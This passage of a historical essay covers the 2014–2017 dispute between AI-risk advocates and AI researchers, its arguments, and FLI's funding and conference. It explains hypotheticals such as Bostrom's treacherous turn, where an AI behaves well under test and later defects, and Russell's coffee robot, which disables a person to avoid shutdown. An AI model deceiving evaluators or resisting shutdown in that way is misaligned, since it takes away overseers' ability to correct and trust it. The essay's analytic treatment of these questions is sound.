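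The fourth premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence, in his sense of skill at finding means to ends, does not determine the ends. People tend to assume instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a stupid goal is stupid. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may understand that people would hate the result, but that gives it no reason to stop. The fifth premise is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro had argued for six years earlier.

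Bostrom spent much of the book on the last premise. A superintelligence told to make people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If told to make them happy instead, it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each correction rules out one bad solution but leaves others that nobody has thought of. Testing might not reveal the problem. A system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals, while people can still switch it off, and a reason to stop cooperating once it is powerful enough to overcome them. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn.

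Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy that all such scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. The objection has force, but it does not make the risk negligible. For example, if someone gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The calculation also leaves out other ways things could go wrong, such as several competing systems pushing humans aside without any one of them getting far ahead. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely, as the researchers' better replies tried to do.

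### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Andrew Ng, who had taught at Stanford and built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous reply. In the Splinter interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He argued that many colonists might be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but that it makes no sense to work on the problem today.

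Ng had two objections, though people usually repeat his joke as a claim about dates alone. He told Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He also said of evil AI, "I don't know how to productively work on that", which is a stronger objection. He pointed to machine translation, where the best systems had been trained on almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. If he was right, safety researchers in 2015 would be studying the wrong kind of machine, because human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

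Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had developed one of the main types of deep network, gave a similar reason for expecting a long wait. In *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a text for his 2015–16 chair at the Collège de France, he wrote that machines were not yet as intelligent as a rat. They lacked common sense, which he thought they would have to acquire as animals do, by observing the world without anyone labeling everything for them. He compared this unsupervised learning to the sponge of a chocolate cake, of which researchers knew how to make only the icing and the cherry. He thought working out how to do it might take many years or several decades, and admitted that nobody really knew.

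The advocates argued for starting safety work early because it might take decades, so their case did not depend on human-level AI being close. Yampolskiy makes this point against the objection that AI is too far away to worry about, and adds that AI might come earlier than expected. When LeCun said on Facebook that any danger was at least a few decades away, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that this was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. He complained that LeCun wrote as though he were disagreeing with someone.

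Suppose two people both give human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, and both want safety research finished by then. One thinks the research will take 5 years, so she can wait 20 years before starting. The other thinks it will take 20 years, so he has to start within 5. If he followed her schedule, he would finish in year 40, 15 years too late. Reporters often asked when AI would arrive, but these two people would give the same answer despite disagreeing about when to start the research.

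Ng's stronger objection was that nobody can do useful safety research before the right algorithms exist, in which case a long lead time is no help. This example does not fit that objection, because both people in it assume that early work counts. Russell had given a partial answer in an interview, recorded in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). People can give a machine a goal by writing it down or by reinforcement, which means rewarding the machine when it does something good. But somebody still has to define when the reward comes, and a mistake there causes the same trouble as a mistake in a written goal. Russell's point applies to any algorithm that learns from reward, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

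LeCun and Muehlhauser roughly agreed on the date but were answering different questions. Ng and Russell disagreed directly about whether anyone could do useful work without knowing how the machine would be designed. Russell had the better argument about the problem of specifying goals, but it was much less clear that he was right about other safety problems, such as checking what a network has learned, where the details of the design matter more.

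### Would machines want anything?

LeCun's main objection was that an intelligent machine would have no reason to have human instincts unless its designers deliberately built them in. In the Collège de France text, he wrote that people find it hard to imagine an intelligent being without human qualities and faults because humans are the only example they have. Evolution gave people an instinct to preserve themselves, a tendency to turn violent when threatened, and a desire for resources so that they would not starve, but a machine has no such history. Inverse reports that he told an audience at New York University that AI would therefore not care about being switched off. LeCun (2019) made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

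Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had a related complaint, which Naam quotes. He said the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be extremely good at answering questions without ever deciding for itself what to do.

Both men were right that the ability to solve problems does not come with a survival instinct. Bostrom agreed, since he argued in his orthogonality thesis that high intelligence does not bring any particular set of desires. The advocates claimed that a machine, like Omohundro's chess robot, can have a reason to stay on without having an instinct to.

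Muehlhauser told LeCun that he knew of nobody worried about malevolent AI, and quoted Russell's explanation of the real concern. When a system maximises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between cooling a factory and keeping fish alive. Its objective counts only the factory's output, which always rises with more cooling, so the program sends all 100 units to the factory. The fish die because the designers left them out of the objective, not because the program hates fish or was given a drive to kill them.

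Russell later applied the same reasoning to the off switch in an online exchange with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, which *LessWrong* readers preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan always includes pressing the button. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time without pressing the button and 100 per cent of the time if it presses it. Russell emphasised that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to act this way.

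The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a robot whose only objective is coffee. Suppose the designers also subtract a penalty for disabling people, worth half a cup of coffee. The penalty is far larger than the hundredth of a cup the robot gains by pressing the button, so it leaves the person alone. An engineer will naturally say that anyone sensible would include such a penalty.

LeCun said something similar in the Facebook post that Muehlhauser was answering. He thought a robot takeover would require many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. The advocates replied that designers would have to foresee every important omission from an objective, and that a more capable system would find more of them. They also expected pressure to cut corners. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That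 Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, warned that arms races might lead to faster deployment than people would otherwise want.

At first, the two sides were talking about different things. LeCun denied that machines would have instincts, which the advocates had not claimed. They still disagreed about an engineering question, which was whether competent people working in a hurry would notice the missing penalty before they switched the machine on. LeCun had long experience of building systems that companies used, including one that read between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques written in the United States in the late 1990s. But a cheque reader cannot do much harm when its designers get the objective slightly wrong, so this experience was limited evidence about machines that could act freely in the world. LeCun wrote that people would one day have to work out how to align machines'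 values with human ones, but he thought they could leave it for a few decades.

### Limits on an intelligence explosion

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, disputed the second premise. Tom Dietterich, who worked on machine learning at Oregon State University, and Horvitz had both served on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Littman had made a similar argument in January, comparing "runaway intelligence" with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and with the NP-completeness of problems associated with intelligence.

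Computational complexity is the study of how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If a planner has to choose yes or no for each of 50 items and can find the best plan only by checking every combination, there are 2^50, or about a million billion, combinations to check. Each extra item doubles the number. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings make 1,024. NP-complete problems, which include many kinds of scheduling and route planning, have no known method that avoids such growth in the worst cases. If designing a better mind is like this, each generation of AI will have to work enormously harder for a small improvement, and the intelligence explosion will stall.

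Bostrom's formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Assume, for illustration, that an AI does all its own design work and that its effort is proportional to its ability. Everything then depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| As ability doubles, recalcitrance... | Rate of improvement | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | doubles | ability doubles again and again at regular intervals |
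| doubles | stays the same | ability grows by equal steps |
| quadruples | halves | progress keeps slowing down |

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect the lower rows for some problems, but it does not establish which row describes the design of minds. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work.

The advocates could also answer that worst cases are the wrong test. Human engineers face the same mathematical limits and manage with approximations and rules of thumb. A machine that finds much better solutions than people do can be dangerous even if those solutions are imperfect. Hawking and colleagues had noted that no physical law prevents matter from performing more advanced computations than a human brain. This is a good reason to think that human intelligence is not the upper limit, but it doesn't show how quickly machines would surpass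 it.

Dietterich and Horvitz allowed for this answer, since they thought a system that redesigned itself might still make "significant jumps". They therefore contradicted Good's picture of improvement without an obvious end, but not the claim that machines could far exceed people. They also pointed out that a system in charge of weapons or a large part of the financial markets would not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. On that view, people could lose control of a machine without an intelligence explosion, and the complexity argument does not rule out this danger.

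LeCun raised a different objection to the premise that one project would get far ahead. He expected progress to be gradual and open, because no organisation, however powerful, could work out the nature of intelligence alone. If so, rivals would always be close behind, which directly contradicted Bostrom's scenario. LeCun's view described the field well in 2015, when companies published their methods and researchers copied one another within months. Whether companies would keep publishing once their methods became extremely valuable depended more on business and politics than on computer science.

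### Arguing without a machine to test

Machine learning researchers trusted arguments they could check on a working system. Bostrom's argument was about a system that did not exist and whose design nobody knew. A critic could find every step plausible and still point out that such reasoning about unfamiliar machines had often been wrong. The founders of AI, for example, had expected to make significant progress in one summer. Without experiments, nobody could tell which step, if any, was wrong.

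The advocates admitted much of this. Russell told GiveWell in February 2014 that there was "no obvious framework" in which to study the risks rigorously, and he thought this was partly why his colleagues had discussed them so little. In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" on long-term questions and got the impression that most people in the field were not interested. Even Yampolskiy, who compares some skeptics to people who deny climate change, concedes that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, because nobody can test superintelligent systems for safety.

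To build the missing framework, Russell suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers. He expected it to take a few years after that to publish a framework and get some useful technical results. Government science agencies might then pay for a full programme, but he thought they were unlikely to do so earlier. Russell accepted the researchers' standard of evidence and treated the lack of evidence as a reason to begin work. His coffee robot is a small example of what such work can achieve. Anyone can check the calculation, and it refutes the claim that a machine needs an instinct to resist being switched off, though it cannot show what a superintelligence would do.

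A harder question was whether experiments on more capable systems would settle the matter. McAllester, whom Alexander counted among the worried researchers, thought that the early stages of general AI would be safe and would provide "an excellent test bed" for making it friendly. Goertzel had said the same in 2010. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument against relying on such tests, because a system that can tell it is being tested may behave well only to pass.

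Critics could fairly complain that this makes the theory hard to refute, because good behavior in a test is then only weak evidence of safety. But the problem affects only systems capable enough to understand the test and plan around it. Tests of simpler systems, which people would presumably build first, could still show whether goals go wrong in the way the advocates expected. The two sides were closer than they sounded on the value of early experiments, but they disagreed about how long the safe period would last.

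### Did both sides want the same thing?

In May 2015 Scott Alexander answered Naam in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He listed worried researchers and argued that there was hardly a controversy. He said the skeptics kept making two points: nobody was close to human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his account, skeptics and believers both opposed panic and bans, and both thought a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems, but the skeptics stressed the first point and the believers the second.

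Alexander had some good evidence. LeCun, perhaps the most vocal skeptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He compared this to the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was in wide use. Horvitz, whom newspapers also presented as a skeptic, had told a radio interviewer that even a small chance of some of these scenarios made it worth "investing time and effort to be proactive".

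But the claim fits some people much better than others. Ng did not know how anyone could work productively on the problem, so he had no reason to want a couple of bright people to try. He also expected human-level AI far later than most of the advocates did, although Alexander wrote that the two sides did not differ about when it would arrive. Among the advocates, Musk was already talking about national and international regulation. Alexander had found the most moderate version of each position, and those versions were close.

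He also conceded one serious disagreement, over how quickly people needed to act. This seemed to depend mostly, he wrote, on whether a "hard takeoff" would leave them no time to prepare. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers understood that possibility.

This is a large concession, because the speed of the takeoff can change when safety research has to start even if the forecast for human-level AI stays the same. If the man who thinks this research needs 20 years expects human-level AI in year 25 and superintelligence within a week after that, he has to start by year 5. If he expects superintelligence to take another 20 years, he can start in year 25, study real human-level systems while he works, and finish just in time. The speed also changes what kind of work makes sense. People who expect a slow takeoff can reasonably build systems, see what goes wrong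 and fix it, while those who expect a sudden one need a theory that works the first time.

So both sides could support a small amount of early research and still disagree about how urgent it was, how much of it they needed and what the researchers should do. Both could accept "a couple of bright people" partly because the proposal was so modest.

### The argument in Montreal

David Krueger, an AI risk advocate, was already working in deep learning. An online course on neural networks had persuaded him in 2012 that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where his supervisors included Bengio, one of the leading figures in deep learning. In a 2026 memoir, he recalls expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or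 had not really thought about it. Most of them turned out not to have really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

AI risk came up more often after *Superintelligence* appeared. According to Krueger, the press coverage annoyed practically all AI researchers, who considered it ignorant speculation and discussed the risk only because they felt they had to defend themselves. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the concerns, then sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists", though not entirely. The thread grew to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

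Krueger reproduces his first message, which quoted a passage from the research document that accompanied the letter. The passage was about systems that would avoid being switched off because this would stop them from completing their task. He noted that researchers had not yet worked out how to build a reliable off switch for such a system. He wanted "a radical refocusing of research" onto the risks, which goes well beyond a couple of bright people working on preliminary problems. He thought political change was an even bigger priority, because competition would push companies and countries to use powerful AI for its immediate benefits.

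Krueger recounts much less of the other side's case. He most vividly remembers Bengio remarking, in a conversation from around the same time, that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a bigger network must be more intelligent, but it does not address Bostrom's premises about goals. Krueger concludes that the objections were poor then and still are. However, he has spent his career arguing for the opposite view and is recalling some of these conversations after more than ten years, so a colleague who has the other 45 emails might remember better arguments.

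His account suggests that Russell's standing helped less than Alexander might have hoped. Some of Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of programming intelligence by hand, so they could accept that an eminent AI researcher was worried while still believing that nobody who understood deep learning shared his concern.

As Krueger remembers it, by about 2016 Bengio had gone from dismissing the concern to calling it valid and saying it was probably good for a few people to think about it, although there were more pressing problems. Other researchers also became more polite. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision.

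## Money, motives and seriousness: what each side suspected

Many people on both sides suspected that their opponents had reasons other than the evidence for their opinions. AI researchers thought some advocates profited from fear, while advocates thought researchers were protecting their careers.

### Fear of another AI winter

Researchers complained above all about hype. In a 2013 Google+ post, quoted at length in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014), LeCun wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype". He said people exaggerated what their programs could do, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and faced a backlash when they could not deliver. Neural networks had already gone through this twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. LeCun advised journalists to ignore any start-up that boasted of "90% accuracy" on some random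 task, and to be even more suspicious if it claimed to copy the principles of the human brain.

A year later, after Musk's speech about summoning the demon, an article in Slate applied LeCun's complaint to Musk. The article argued that when AI fails to meet expectations from science fiction, harsh cuts to research budgets often follow. Alexander quotes this passage with approval in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

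This use of LeCun's argument assumes that warnings about AI can raise expectations as a start-up's promises do. A start-up disappoints its investors when a product it promised fails, but Musk had not promised a product. The warnings could still have raised expectations, because anyone who fears superintelligence has to believe that AI could become extremely capable, and newspaper readers might conclude that it soon would. However, neither Slate nor Alexander pointed to a budget that the warnings had affected.

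The history of AI winters is mostly evidence of overoptimism and hype among AI researchers themselves. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed histories of AI and got the impression that some of the field's founders had expected something like human-level AI within a couple of decades. Marcus, a psychologist who criticised exaggeration about AI from any source, later wrote in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, that many leading researchers had "fanned the flames of hype". His examples include a 1966 project in which MIT's AI laboratory assigned Gerald Sussman to solve vision in one summer, and a 2015 newspaper interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Google.

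LeCun and Ng did think another AI winter was likely. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports that both said at a December 2015 symposium that research might meet an obstacle that would take years or decades to overcome. The cause would then be technical failure rather than public alarm. No AI winter came in the following decade, but this doesn't prove that the warnings were harmless, since rapid progress would probably have sustained funding whatever Musk said.

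### Regulation and public fear

Researchers also worried that frightened voters and politicians would restrict their work. The Slate writer thought the fear might do harm beyond regulation. In a passage preserved in Subrealism's *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014), the writer called the reaction a "technopanic" and compared Musk to the village elder in an old horror film who sends a mob with pitchforks to the castle. Many people already felt helpless in front of a computer, the writer argued, and talk of demons would teach them to fear the machine instead of learning to use it. The writer still agreed with Musk that programmers alone should not decide what happens to AI.

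One objection Yampolskiy collected was "keep it quiet," made by people who feared that public discussion of AI risk would cost researchers their funding, bring in regulation or set off another AI winter. He also reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, worried about its effect on the field's development and funding. He names none of these researchers and is a partisan, but his account suggests that at least a few researchers judged a safety paper partly by how it might harm their own interests.

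The fear of regulation had some basis. Musk had already said he was inclined to want regulatory oversight, and in July 2015 Bostrom said that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, as CIO's *Future of Life* (2015) reports. Other supporters disagreed. Staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that it would be premature to campaign for regulation because both the risks and the possible policies were poorly understood. They guessed that technical safety research would make regulation less likely, since the public would see computer scientists dealing with the problem. There was much less evidence that the advocates wanted to ban AI research, and Alexander said their leaders opposed a ban.

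### Who was qualified to worry

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, doubted that newcomers understood how hard it is to make programs handle bigger problems. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that people with 20 or 30 years in the field "know this problem of complexity and scaling a little better". Computer scientists had often found that something possible in principle, with unlimited resources, was impossible in practice. But Selman did support safety research. He had contributed to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) open letter and research document, and he thought "a few people" should try to define the problem of runaway AI.

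The press deserved some of the anger directed at the advocates. The magazine accused the BBC and CNET of turning FLI's mild letter into a story about protecting humanity from machines, without interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was also alarmed by the coverage. *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence* points out that the New York Times had printed an article called "Artificial Intelligence as a Threat" in its Fashion and Style section.

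The complaint about credentials was partly fair. MIRI had published little in journals, and many of the best-known writers among the advocates had never built a learning system. A reader working with a large music-streaming dataset commented on Alexander's post, advising him to build a machine learning model himself to get a feel for the difficulties. Alexander replied that his programming skills "could fit in a thimble".

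Yampolskiy answers this kind of objection by saying that people can understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons without having worked in a laboratory. The comparison supports the claim that a danger exists, but it is less useful for judging how likely the danger is or when it will arrive. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can see that an engineered virus might spread, but is a poor judge of how hard it is to make one.

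Stuart Russell clearly had technical skill, but Krueger's colleagues in deep learning still dismissed him as a man of "good old-fashioned AI". The label fit his safety work poorly, since his 2015 FLI project was about machines that learn what people value.

Alexander complained that the demand for credentials kept changing. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up, people told him that no real expert agreed with them. Krueger's colleagues had in effect narrowed the requirement again, from expertise in AI to expertise in deep learning. Requiring deep learning expertise can be reasonable when a question depends on how deep networks work, but whether a system's goals match its users' wishes is a broader question.

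### Books, donations and small budgets

LeCun did accuse Ray Kurzweil of profiting from predictions about AI. In a 2015 interview, reproduced in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said Kurzweil "sells a lot of books this way" and had contributed nothing to the science of AI. But Kurzweil was an optimist who looked forward to the singularity, so the remark is not evidence that LeCun suspected Bostrom or MIRI of the same motive.

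The risk organisations depended on people who believed in the risk. According to GiveWell's August 2015 review, MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013. MIRI could not have kept going if its donors had decided that AI was safe, so it had a financial interest in keeping people worried. But the sums were small, and a programmer who mainly wanted to be rich had much better options in 2015. Nobody could show that the financial interest had produced the belief, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both argued for the risk years before it attracted much money.

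### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was responding to the field's own experts: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". A writer at Popular Science had just described FLI's letter as calm and not very urgent about superintelligence. After Musk's promise, he added an update admitting that he might have underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is" and predicting that the gift would keep "the great AI panic of 2015" going.

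FLI asked for proposals worth about $6 million in total, for research projects and for centres on policy and forecasting. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports nearly 300 applicants, while GiveWell reports over 300 applications asking for almost $100 million. The response shows that many researchers were at least willing to attach their names to the subject, though some may have applied only for the money.

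Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the selection process. Open Philanthropy's technical adviser Dario Amodei, who later led the AI company Anthropic, was one of the people who read first-round applications on its behalf. Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute would have to reject promising work, and it added $1,186,000.

Open Philanthropy's contribution also let FLI fund short projects despite a condition on Musk's $6 million, which FLI had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If FLI had committed $2 million for the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects, only $1.5 million would have gone to continuing projects in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent. Some applicants also agreed to spread their work over more years.

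On 1 July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects and held back the other $4 million of Musk's gift for the areas that proved most promising. The largest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), so the other 36 averaged about $150,000 for up to three years of work.

The winners came from both camps:

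- Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre shared a grant of £1 million, about $1.5 million, for policy and technical research.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems' interests aligned with human values.
- Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led projects on machines that learn what people value.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former president of AAAI, worked on systems that explain their decisions.
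- Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, studied how a learning system can notice that it has met a situation it cannot handle.
- Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons.

The advocates' institutes clearly gained from the alarm. The joint grant was about a fifth of the programme's money, and University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. But the programme also paid prominent researchers who disagreed with Bostrom. Dietterich, for instance, could keep his view of the intelligence explosion while using FLI's money to study the "unknown unknowns" that designers fail to anticipate.

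Recipients naturally praised the programme. Francesca Rossi, president of the organisation that runs the IJCAI conferences and another grant winner, said that it was "much needed" and filled a gap in international funding. Ng, who had dismissed worries about evil AI, said at the December symposium that he was "actually glad" other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it. His comment is better evidence that the work had become respectable, because he was not speaking as a grant recipient.

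Open Philanthropy helped fund the programme and was pleased with the results, but it also published some of the most specific criticism. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the long application was hardly worth the effort for so little money, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did disappear between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. If so, the programme reached the fewest people in deep learning, where, according to Krueger, Russell's name also carried the least weight.

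Open Philanthropy's disclosures would also interest anyone who suspected that a small circle of friends was funding one another. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. His predecessor, Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell, and another analyst who took part in the decisions was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. An honest funder should publish such connections. Open Philanthropy judged that the review panel had chosen proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either academics or the existing safety groups, but outsiders could not check this because the rejected proposals remained confidential.

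### What industry was spending

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in a news report carried by Malay Mail (2015) that "so far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent". He exaggerated slightly, since MIRI had been spending money on safety for years, but on a far smaller scale. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that as many as 170 start-ups were pursuing AI in January 2015. Facebook and Baidu had opened laboratories under LeCun and Ng. Google paid $400 million for DeepMind in January 2014, according to Utopia or Dystopia's *Jumping Off The Technological Hype-Cycle and the AI Coup*, though Alexander puts the price at about $500 million.

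| What the money was for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, one year (2013) | about $1 million | GiveWell |
| MIRI, one year (2014) | $1.2 million | GiveWell |
| FLI's 37 grants, up to three years (2015) | about $7 million | Kumar |
| A new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2015) | $15 million | Conn |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind (2014) | $400 million | Utopia or Dystopia |
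| Launch of OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory (2015) | $1 billion | Conn |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because one is the purchase price of a company and the OpenAI figure is the backing announced at its launch, not a year's spending. Even so, at the lower price, Google paid as much for one company as MIRI and Bostrom's institute together would have spent in about 180 years. If money distorts people's opinions about AI, people who built AI were far more exposed to it than those who warned about it.

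### Salaries and unread arguments

Yampolskiy makes this accusation directly. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and he compares AI companies to tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. Krueger puts it more gently, writing that deep learning had been the underdog for years and that, just as it began to succeed, its leaders did not want to consider that success might be bad.

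The comparison with tobacco is unfair in an important way. Yampolskiy himself writes that the oil companies denied the harm "despite knowing better", but LeCun and Ng had no secret evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe, and nobody else had proof of it.

Salaries were also a poor predictor of people's opinions. DeepMind's founders, whom Google had just made rich, had some of the strongest financial reasons to dismiss the risks, but they asked Google for an ethics board, and Legg told the December symposium that it was "only responsible" to prepare in advance. Musk had also invested in an AI company. Selman and Dietterich, who were skeptical of an intelligence explosion, worked at universities. Careers may still have influenced which questions researchers found interesting, but nobody could measure that.

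The advocates had better evidence that critics had not read their arguments. In a December 2014 essay, preserved in The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), Etzioni said the popular fear assumes that a smart computer "will create its own goals". Alexander answered a similar remark by pointing out that Bostrom worried about machines that pursue the goals people give them. GiveWell's staff looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks by contacting senior computer scientists, attending FLI's conference and reading an online discussion of *Superintelligence*. They found the objections largely unconvincing, and agreed with Russell that many critics were answering a weaker argument about conscious machines with negative emotions.

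GiveWell was not a neutral judge, given its staff's friendships, and its finding fits some critics much better than others. Dietterich and Horvitz's argument about complexity directly addressed one of Bostrom's premises, and Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work yet was a serious objection to funding it. Etzioni was answering what he called the "popular dystopian vision", which many newspaper readers held. The advocates could have complained about that vision too, since the press printed pictures of the Terminator beside their names.

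### What people said in private

Russell's claim that senior colleagues were privately coming to take the risk seriously was harder to check, because he named nobody. One case supports him, because McAllester was less reassured in an email than his AAAI subgroup had been in its report. FLI kept reporters out of its Puerto Rico conference so that researchers could speak candidly.

Other evidence suggests that some researchers had no hidden fears. The strangers Krueger met at conferences had no audience to impress, and they seemed uninterested rather than secretly afraid. Selman said openly that he could not rule out a bad outcome, but also that it was "not that big of a worry for us". Some researchers may well have hidden their fears, but a few conversations could not show how many.

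### When every answer confirms the suspicion

Some of these accusations were hard to disprove because almost any response seemed to support them. Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On this view, a researcher who reads Bostrom carefully and still disagrees looks either dull or biased.

GiveWell reasoned in a similar way about the researchers who signed FLI's letter. If they meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, people who should have been examining the danger were not doing so, which was also a reason for concern. Such neglect can make a real danger worse, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

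Skeptics could also find a reason to distrust anyone who was worried, whatever their background. One of Alexander's readers compared worried AI researchers to astrophysicists who keep expecting to find life on Mars, arguing that optimists are more likely to choose such a career. Alexander replied that people could distrust AI researchers as biased or outsiders as ignorant, but that anyone who did both had "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader objected that the two groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is logically possible, but anyone who believes it cannot accept LeCun's or Ng's reassurance on authority either, because they chose careers in AI too.

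## 2015 to 2017: the meetings meant to close the gap

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

By the end of 2014, the two groups had argued mostly through journalists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted them to meet in person, so it held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Popular Science reported that roughly 70 people attended and that FLI had planned the event for at least six months, so the planning began before Musk's remark about "summoning the demon".

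The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited no reporters to its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and set the rule that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission" (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Researchers could therefore admit to a worry, or call someone else's silly, without being quoted in the press. The rule also makes it hard to check what was said, because most of what survives is FLI's own programme and the slides that speakers agreed to release.

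Nine of the scientific organising committee's eleven members worked in AI: Russell and his textbook's co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Horvitz and Selman from the 2009 panel, Francesca Rossi, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, and DeepMind's three founders. The other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute was on the committee. The support came from the risk advocates' side. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, reported that Tallinn funded the conference, and FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ran it. A skeptical researcher who opened the invitation would have seen mostly colleagues' names, though Russell and DeepMind's Legg had worried about AI risk for years and were hardly neutral.

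One of the five three-hour sessions covered superintelligence. The other four were a general overview and sessions on jobs, law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell spoke about the "how and when" on Sunday morning. The organisers asked everyone to wait until four o'clock to ask whether such machines would have goals and what would happen after that. Separating these questions was sensible, because much of the quarrel in the press had come from people answering one as if it were the other.

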